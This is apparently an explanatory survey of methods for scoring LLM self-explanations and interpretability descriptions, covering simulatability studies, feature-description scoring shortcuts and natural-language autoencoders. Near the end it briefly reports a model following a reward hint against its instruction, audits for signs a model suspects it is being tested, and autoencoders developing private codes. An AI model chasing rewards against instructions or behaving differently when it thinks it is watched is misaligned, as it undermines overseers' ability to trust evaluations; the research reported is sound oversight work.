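Readers disagree about which of a model's other answers they can predict from an explanation. Some annotators thought they could use an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans to predict how the model would compare turtles with sharks, and others thought they could not. Chen and colleagues therefore had annotators decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer, allowing them to use common sense.

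On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 per cent. In one failure, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then said it is not hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong second answer. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between the raters' own scores). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models any easier to predict.

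A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret because nobody measured how well the readers would have done without the explanations. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts and ignored the explanations might have scored nearly as well. Reassuringly, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen. Bad explanations clearly make readers' predictions worse, but this check didn't measure how much ordinary ones help.

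### From yes or no to whole texts

Readers can't predict the exact wording of a letter, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks only whether the new text contains what the explanation leads a reader to expect. The method splits the explanation into small pieces of information. A test input counts as predictable if every piece applies to it, and precision is the share of the pieces that appear in the model's new output. Suppose the explanation is that the assistant's refusals state the applicant's figure, cite the limit and give a date for reapplying. If the next refusal does the first two but gives no date, precision is 2/3.

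Limpijankit and colleagues tried this on news summaries and medical advice. When students checked GPT-4 Turbo's output, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for advice. A larger automated run with three models gave 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for advice. The summary explanations were also more general, scoring about 0.5 against 0.2 to 0.3 for the advice explanations. The researchers suggest that models describe a skill, such as summarizing, better than they describe decisions that draw on stored knowledge, where a small change in the symptoms can change the advice completely.

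Both the summary and medical scores have weaknesses that complicate the comparison. The researchers told the model to keep its summary explanations abstract, and an explanation such as "include the key event" fits almost any article and describes what a reader would expect from a summary anyway. In the medical task, GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 per cent of the explanations correctly, and only 52 of the 90 test questions it wrote contained every detail they needed.

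For a bank, the bigger problem is that this kind of precision doesn't measure anything the explanation leaves out. A letter that gives the figure, the limit and a date would still score perfectly if it then proposed a waiver when the reader had expected a refusal. An operator that adapts the method should list the decision as one of the pieces.

### Subtracting what the reader already knew

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) had already supplied the missing comparison. It defines simulatability as the reader's accuracy in predicting the model's output with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. People originally made these predictions, but by 2020 researchers had begun to train models to make them. The difference can be negative. In a variant where trained models predicted the correct answers to commonsense questions,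 explanations written by people raised accuracy by 19 to 21 points, while explanations written by a model lowered it by about 6 points.

A plain difference puts good readers at a disadvantage, because they have little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

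Suppose a new caseworker predicts the assistant's decisions correctly 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent of the time with them. Her normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations remove a net 30 per cent of her errors. An experienced colleague improves from 85 to 88 per cent, a normalized gain of 0.03/0.15 = 0.20. The newcomer's raw gain is three times her colleague's (9 points against 3), but her normalized gain is only 1.5 times as large. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means that the reader predicted worse with the explanations. Dividing by a small error rate also magnifies noise. For a reader who is already right 97 per cent of the time, one more correct prediction in a hundred gives a gain of 0.33.

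### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets. Six were ordinary tables of records, used for questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whether a person earns more than $50,000. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

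For each question from a table, they found another row that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, so that the changed cases stayed realistic and close to the original. Questions further from the original test something else. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the reader must predict how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill. The answer depends mainly on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. The procedure produced 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models, four of them among the 18, served as readers. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

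On average, the explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions of that model's behaviour. Normalized gains ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Depending on the model explained, prediction accuracy was 64 to 75 per cent without explanations and 70 to 82 per cent with them. Among the very small models, larger ones had higher gains, but the largest commercial models did no better than some modest-sized open ones. Gains varied more by subject than by model, averaging 43 per cent on the diabetes records and 6 per cent on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30 per cent.

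To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the other models' explanations kept 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of the help to a reader comes from a good account of why some competent model would give that answer. If a bank measured a gain of 0.35 for its assistant, the margin over another model's explanations would be closer than the full 0.35 to the amount the assistant had disclosed about itself.

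The gain also depends on the reader. The normalized figures below are calculated from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report for each reader, though the last two readers covered a smaller sample.

| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 |
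| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |

Normalizing narrows the gap between weak and strong readers but does not close it, partly because the weaker readers predict changes too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 30 to 39 per cent of the time without an explanation and 15 to 20 per cent with one. The two stronger readers made this mistake 17 and 21 per cent of the time without an explanation. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting a reader's tendency to overestimate the effect of small edits, and a caseworker who had used the assistant for a month might not need that correction.

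Across the ten models for which the paper gives figures, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes cases in which the readers would have been wrong anyway. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that rule. An auditor would worry about this pattern in lending, where an explanation may cite a neutral rule that the model stops following when the applicant's sex changes.

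Randomness in the model's answers explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers sampled Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated how well a reader who always knew its most likely answer would do. That reader would reach a normalized gain of 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent using the explanations.

All of these tasks are yes-or-no classifications, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending the method to free text as an open problem. A loan form is much like a row in a table, so the bank could copy the design if it first sorted the letters into refusals and waivers, but it would not learn why a letter was curt.

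### When people make the predictions

So far, the readers have mostly been models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth gave people and models the same kind of test. They used questions from StrategyQA and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and varied how the follow-up questions were written. Language models wrote three sets freely. The other four sets each made one kind of change: replacing a key word with a related one, strengthening or weakening a quantifier ("all birds" to "some birds"), adding background facts, or denying an assumption in the original question.

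Two models acted as judges, and explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger judge's by about 0.15. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer made little difference. The type of follow-up question affected the gain, in different ways for each judge. On questions with added background facts, the stronger judge was already right 63 per cent of the time without an explanation, compared with 41 per cent for the weaker one, so it had much less room to improve. Replacing a key word most often produced the largest gain for the weaker judge, while changing quantifiers worked well for the stronger one. A researcher could therefore obtain a large effect by selecting a weak judge and the question types that favour it.

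A score of 41 per cent on yes-or-no questions is worse than tossing a coin, probably because the judges could decline to guess. Hong and Roth report separately how often the judges guessed. If a missing guess counts as an error, an explanation can raise the score just by making a judge willing to answer.

The results for people look very different. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. The change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on the type of question. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5 when they had the explanations.

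Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models. That is a generous reading of a two-point gain in accuracy, and they acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well. Confidence rose far more than accuracy. Some of that rise may come from seeing the same question twice, but a caseworker who becomes much more confident and hardly more accurate is less able to tell when to query a draft.

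The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that federal programmes provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and inferred how the model would answer a question about which students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled volunteers with a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the answer. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, another volunteer decided the model would call police work dangerous. This inference was reasonable, but it led the volunteer to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

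The model judge agreed with the volunteers' predictions on only about 60 per cent of the questions they answered, which is not far above chance when there are two possible answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But those annotators had passed an exam on a strict rule of implication, whereas the volunteers were guessing as ordinary users would. A model judge that matches trained annotators may therefore not match an operator's staff.

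### Readers that solve the task themselves

When the reader is a model, it can use its own knowledge to make predictions. If the model being explained usually answers calculus questions correctly, an "explanation" that is really a calculus lesson would help a reader predict its answers, even if the lesson's writer knew nothing about the model. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) gave this warning early on in *ALMANACS*, and they built a benchmark from questions with no correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and odd hypothetical situations. Their reader, GPT-4, saw ten earlier questions with a model's answers and explanations, then predicted how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question, without seeing an explanation for that question. The new questions contained details that were not in the earlier ones.

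None of four kinds of explanation, including the models' own written reasons, reliably helped GPT-4 predict the two models' answers better than it could from the ten questions and answers alone. Its average error, measured by a standard distance between predicted and actual probabilities, was 0.10 and 0.08 for the two models without explanations, and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. GPT-4 could use explanations that contained useful information. For an artificial model whose rule the researchers knew, a rough description of the rule cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. The explanations also had no clear overall benefit for ten people who repeated part of the test, although some kinds helped them with questions about hiring.

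Several differences could explain the contrast with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. The two models in *ALMANACS* were small and are now very old. Its readers saw ten of the model's answers in both conditions, from which they could already learn a lot, and the explanations they read were for questions other than the ones they had to predict. In the later study, readers saw one answer, its explanation and a close variant of the same case, where an explanation is most likely to help. That study also used mostly familiar prediction tasks, which *ALMANACS* avoids.

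*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) shows that explanations can score well on familiar tasks even when the system producing them cannot examine the model. The paper compared systems that explain simple classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. An evaluator model read each explanation and predicted which way the classifier's probability would move after an edit to the input. The highest score, 0.74, went to a language model that had no tools for examining the classifier and relied on general knowledge of the subject. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, where that feature was the number of prior crimes, the same language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, with chance at 0.50. Its explanations had described reoffending in general, which happened to match how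 the original classifier behaved.

In a survival game where the models being explained had unusual goals, such as hoarding items, general knowledge helped much less and every ordinary system scored 0.20 or lower. The paper's method raised the score to 0.46 by testing each claim in a draft explanation on the model before releasing the explanation. Asking the explainer to reflect on and rewrite its draft did not improve the score. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the improved explanations help people.

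*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest case against automated readers. The readers, four open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, saw examples of a text classifier's decisions with explanations and then predicted its decisions on new texts. One of the classifiers sorted short biographies by occupation.

In one condition, a reader got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. It still predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's decisions on several datasets. The researchers had chosen texts so that the classifier was wrong on exactly half of them, so a reader that always gave the true class would score 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, a reader must also predict at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same texts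 evidently confuse both readers and classifiers, so a reader can predict some of a classifier's errors without learning anything about that particular classifier.

Explanations helped three of the four readers only slightly, and the effect reversed for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the evidence for "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it, yet both scored 0.712. Telling the reader to imitate the classifier usually made its predictions worse. Poché and colleagues infer that the readers mostly solve the task themselves, but add that this does not prove the readers ignore explanations. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

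Subtracting the accuracy without explanations, as normalized gain does, stops a reader's own knowledge from inflating the score. But when that knowledge already lets the reader predict most of the model's answers, explanations can't improve accuracy much. An explanation that teaches the task, like the calculus lesson, also still gets full credit, so the comparison with explanations from other models is still necessary.

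### Hidden labels and the explanations that reveal them

An obvious remedy is to hide the class names. If the reader has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" instead of "surgeon" or "dentist", it cannot answer from general knowledge, and without examples or explanations it should do no better than chance. Researchers used this remedy in an earlier framework that Poché and colleagues set out to replicate.

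They exposed its weakness with a baseline explanation they call classes-as-concepts, which states only the name of the class that the classifier chose. When the class names are visible, the reader learns that the classifier predicted "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". When they are hidden, the reader learns that Class 0 goes with "surgeon" and can then translate the labels back and solve the task as before. This baseline contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real explanation method in the tests with hidden names.

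Suppose the bank's engineers relabel refusals and waivers as A and B. An explanation that mentions "setting aside the limit" whenever the answer is B reveals that B means a waiver. It might then outscore a faithful account of how the assistant weighs repayments against gaps in employment. Masking the class names in the explanations would not be enough, because a synonym reveals the labels' meaning just as well. Comparing against a reader who has no explanation doesn't help either, because that reader predicts at close to chance and the leaked label therefore shows a large gain.

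Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation in any test with hidden labels, so that a method which fails to beat it gets no credit for revealing names. They also recommend choosing new or difficult tasks and using more of the cases that the explained model gets wrong. They advise repeating the test enough times for stable estimates, reporting effect sizes along with significance, and giving separate results for each of several readers. They favour more capable readers, but these gain less from explanations, so the test needs more cases to detect the difference. Their evidence comes from classifiers and from fairly small readers working without written reasoning, so larger readers might make better use of explanations.

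The most informative cases for the bank would be those in which the assistant departs from what a sensible lender would do, such as giving a waiver to only one of two similar applicants. A model reader can cheaply screen many explanations on such cases, with another model's explanations as a control. The bank would still have to check the result with caseworkers, which is expensive when the effect is small. If accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.88, the bank needs about 1,000 predictions with explanations and 1,000 without, made on separate cases, for the gain to equal its margin of error. At two minutes a prediction, that is about 67 hours of staff time.

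## Scoring descriptions of a model's internal features

Researchers test descriptions of a model's internal features much as they test simulatability, except that the reader uses the description to predict when a feature is active instead of predicting the model's answer. A description such as "unstable employment" is useful to the caseworker only if it matches the cases in which the feature is active.

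### How a feature gets its description

At each token, the activations in one layer of a model form a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds that list as a sum of features:

rebuilt activations = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active the feature is at this token. There may be tens of thousands of features, but nearly all have zero activation at any one token. Training rewards accurate rebuilding from a few features, whether or not people can understand them, so the descriptions have to be added afterwards.

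Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this step in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders. They run a large collection of text through the model, find the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Given "between jobs since March", "a four-month gap in employment" and "on a zero-hours contract", the language model might answer "unstable employment".

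### Simulation: predicting the activation on each token

To score the description, Bills and colleagues give it to a second language model, the simulator, along with passages it has not seen. The simulator predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example:

| Token | She | lost | her | job | in | March |
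|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.88. Doubling every prediction would not change it, so the score measures how well the predictions match where the feature is active and how strongly it is active on each token relative to the others.

In practice, the correlation covers the tokens of many passages at once. A simulator can then earn credit just for recognizing which passages activate the feature, even if it has no idea which words are responsible. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two kinds of credit:

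score = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first term measures how well the simulator ranks tokens within passages, where r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average. The second measures how well it tells passages apart, where r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicts the same activation for every token in a passage has an η̂ of 1, so it scores at most η.

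For 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. A predictor given only the average activation of each passage would have outscored GPT-4 with no information about individual words. GPT-4 did not have those averages, so the comparison is not evidence of cheating, but it shows how poorly a pooled score measures word-level accuracy.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) add in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that simulation takes a lot of compute and measures only correlation. A description may predict when a feature is active but be wrong about its effect on the output. Bills and colleagues also warned that a description of something correlated with the feature can score well and then fail on different text. If most of the passages about unstable work also contained dates, "dates in a work history" might score nearly as well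 as "unstable employment".

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model receives the description and a passage and predicts whether any token in the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. Fuzzing is meant to check that a description picks out the right words as well as the right passages.

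Both tests mix passages on which the feature is active with passages on which it is not. Their usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

Suppose a run has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. A scorer that correctly classifies 16 of the active passages and four of the inactive ones gets 0.80. A scorer that always answers "yes" correctly classifies 20 of the 25 passages but gets only 0.50.

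A description's score depends heavily on which passages are used to test it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a feature that responds to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so the test could not expose a bad description. They also object to averaging scores equally over all features. The ten most frequently active features typically account for about 8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and the features that contribute most tend to be harder to interpret. The average score may therefore be higher than the scores of the descriptions a caseworker is most likely to see.

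### High scores without reading the description

Chen's main result, from December 2026, is that simple rules can beat language models at fuzzing without reading the description or the text. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features, their descriptions and past scoring runs. For 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, the site had 1,001 fuzzing runs scored by two language models, whose balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. A rule that only counts the marked tokens reached 0.969.

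The rule works because Neuronpedia's software marks the two kinds of passage differently. In an active passage, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the passage's peak. In an inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens, equal to the average number of tokens with any activation in the active passages, rounded up. Since many tokens are only weakly active, the inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. If "unstable employment" were active on four words in each active passage but strongly active on only two, the active passages would have two marks and the inactive ones four, so anyone could answer correctly by counting the marks.

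The rule answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages. It requires knowing that number in advance, which is an unfair advantage. A second rule does not need the number and answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It scored 0.905, but Chen had found it after looking at the data, so he preregistered it and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the first rule again scored much higher than the language models (0.981 against 0.794), but there were too few runs to tell whether the second rule also did better than them.

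The stored runs contain the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from a public version of the software. That version reproduced the order of the items in all 2,030 runs he checked, though nobody outside Neuronpedia knows exactly which version the site used.

On other test sets, a scorer can do well using token position alone. Neuronpedia cuts its stored examples to 17 tokens centred on the peak activation, so about 91 per cent of the active ones peak on the ninth token. A "simulator" that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.732. In the current version of delphi, a widely used open-source scoring tool, every inactive passage has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, but only 4.3 per cent of active ones do. Answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

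Chen therefore proposes a condition that a score must meet before it counts as evidence about a description. Let S be the best score that any rule in a family chosen beforehand achieves on the same items without the description. Then

score with the real description > S

score with a shuffled description ≤ S

Neuronpedia's stored runs fail the first part of the condition, because 0.838 is less than 0.969. The second part guards against scorers that do well for reasons unrelated to the description, since they would do equally well with the wrong description. Poché and colleagues similarly advise including an empty explanation in simulatability tests with hidden labels.

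Descriptions can pass such a test if the items are better. For 49 features, Chen cut longer passages at random points so that the peak could fall anywhere. With the commercial model Jev as the simulator, the real descriptions scored 0.331 and shuffled ones 0.013, while the rules based on position scored close to zero. With an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the real descriptions scored 0.194 and shuffled ones 0.019. The descriptions evidently contain information about the features, although these scores are modest.

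The language models on Neuronpedia may not have exploited the marks much either. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, stayed at about 0.86. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage if its central token was unmarked. Gemini may have used position as a shortcut, or those passages may have been harder.

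Chen does not conclude that published rankings of features or sparse autoencoders are wrong, because a shortcut that helps every feature about equally can make the absolute scores meaningless without changing their order. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones ranked the 49 features similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had changed the order. But the test was not very sensitive, so this result does not confirm the rankings either. When Chen planted the position cue in the data for half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts.

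He recommends that future work report the best description-free rule's score beside every score, cut passages at random points, match the marks, and give the within-passage part of simulation scores separately. An operator choosing between tools could ask a vendor for the description-free score, since a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little if counting marks gives 0.97.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

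A description can also be right about a feature that reveals nothing about what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem because many of its methods produce convincing explanations of neural networks with random weights.

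In one demonstration, a randomly initialized language model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes these weak correlations. Other effects remain large after the correction but are no larger than those in a random network.

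For sparse autoencoders, the paper relies on experiments by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialized transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Chen, these features scored close to those of trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues got similar results when the feature directions were random.

One likely reason is that even an untrained network assigns each word its own activations. A feature that is active only on the word "job" can therefore exist before training, and the description "the word 'job'" would predict its activations perfectly. The score would correctly measure the description's accuracy, and shuffling the descriptions would lower it. But it would not show that the model had learned a concept of employment or used one to refuse a loan.

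*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with randomized weights and counting only effects that exceed those found in the copy. This control eliminated some false discoveries when applied to classifiers trained on activations, and it made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomize only some layers, or use a partly trained version of the model, to find out where a pattern comes from. An operator that rents its model cannot run these tests and would have to rely on the developer.

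### Intruder detection

A low score may be caused by the description rather than the feature. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by scoring features without descriptions. In their intruder detection test, an evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature to a similar degree, and has to pick out the one that does not activate it. For the employment feature, four passages might be about lost jobs and temporary contracts, and the intruder about a train timetable. The feature's score is the share of intruders that the evaluator finds, and guessing would give 20 per cent.

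The researchers tried the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. On a smaller set of features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude's had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, though each feature had only three to five tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, agreed less well with people (0.64).

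Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster score, which uses a small model to measure whether the passages that activate a feature are similar in meaning. The correlation with people's intruder scores was 0.48 for this faster score and 0.84 for Claude's intruder scores. They suspect that the small model isn't sensitive enough to the particular words that activate the feature.

In another version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, one much more weakly or strongly than the rest. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the odd one out could only be found by guessing, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 per cent of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. A description written from the strongest examples may therefore be wrong when the feature is weakly active, which matters if the caseworker's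 screen shows every active feature.

Intruder detection shows whether a feature follows a pattern that people can recognize, but not what the pattern is or whether someone has described it correctly. It would presumably give a high score to a feature in an untrained network that is active on a single word.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A newer method describes a model's whole internal state at a given token, instead of one feature at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. In each pair, a verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a short text about them, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor includes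 only the earlier layers.

The two models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each token. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for writing texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations accurately, while a penalty keeps its writing close to the original style. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

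Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

As the score rose, the texts also became more informative. For example, readers could answer more questions about the original passage from them, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on one set of questions about Claude Opus 4.6. But the texts contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later experiment from 2026, gives the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's accuracy as 64 per cent for claims about themes,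 28 per cent for names and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means.

They hoped the reconstructor could help identify false claims. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

### Good reconstruction from false text

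*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much reconstruction depends on true descriptions. One autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B started from Claude's normal summaries and another from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6 per cent of the first verbalizer's claims about the passage and 0.7 per cent of the second's were true. The first verbalizer's figure had been 21 per cent before reinforcement learning. The reconstruction scores may be close partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which helps the reconstructor a lot.

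The training does remove text that serves no purpose. In another test, every starting summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. A false statement survives if it helps the reconstructor, or if no more helpful text takes its place.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in texts from a published verbalizer for the same model. Only about 2 per cent of the changes noticeably damaged the reconstruction. The true share of claims that affect it is probably higher, because the test often misses real effects, but the score evidently depends mostly on the text's general subject. In experiments with artificial data, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes, meaning false wording from which the reconstructor had learned to recover the right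 activations. A separately trained reconstructor could recover little from this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own models, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly lowered the score.

False claims can even become more common as the reconstruction improves. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, saw this in three open models, whereas the rate had stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. They also checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the original passage did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims the autoencoders generated. Yet the generated text still contained enough clues for a separate language model, which had not seen the passage, to pick its true continuation from ten candidates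 at least 96 per cent of the time.

Lek and colleagues show that the score can also fail to reward true information. If the activations are equally likely to point up, down, left or right, a description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues instead have the reconstructor remove noise added to the activations, a task where knowing "horizontal" does help. In their tests, this method kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

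### Identifying a state without explaining it

False details about a passage are at least easy to check against the passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) raises a more basic objection to claims about what the model is doing. Its example is a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second half says what the state does, and the reconstruction might be just as good if that half were deleted or replaced with a false account.

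For the bank, the text might read, "The applicant has a gap in employment, and the model is about to refuse her because of it." An accurate reconstruction would be evidence that the activations contain information about the gap, but it would not show that the gap is the reason for the refusal, which is what the caseworker wants to know.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with testing an explanation by intervention. When a model answered that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, researchers found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

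One experiment in the original paper bears on the objection. The prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Words about the role of a state can therefore affect both the reconstruction and the model. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such words raise the score only by moving the reconstruction closer to the original, and that the evidence about the model's behaviour came from the intervention. This seems right, but it also means that they go too far in describing the score as completely insensitive to such claims.

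They also acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the texts as hypotheses and check them with other methods. But they worry that the most important claims are the hardest to check. Anthropic uses the method in audits to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and these signs become rarer when the test is more realistic. However, they would also become rarer if the activations only recorded that a prompt looked like a standard benchmark, without any belief about being tested.

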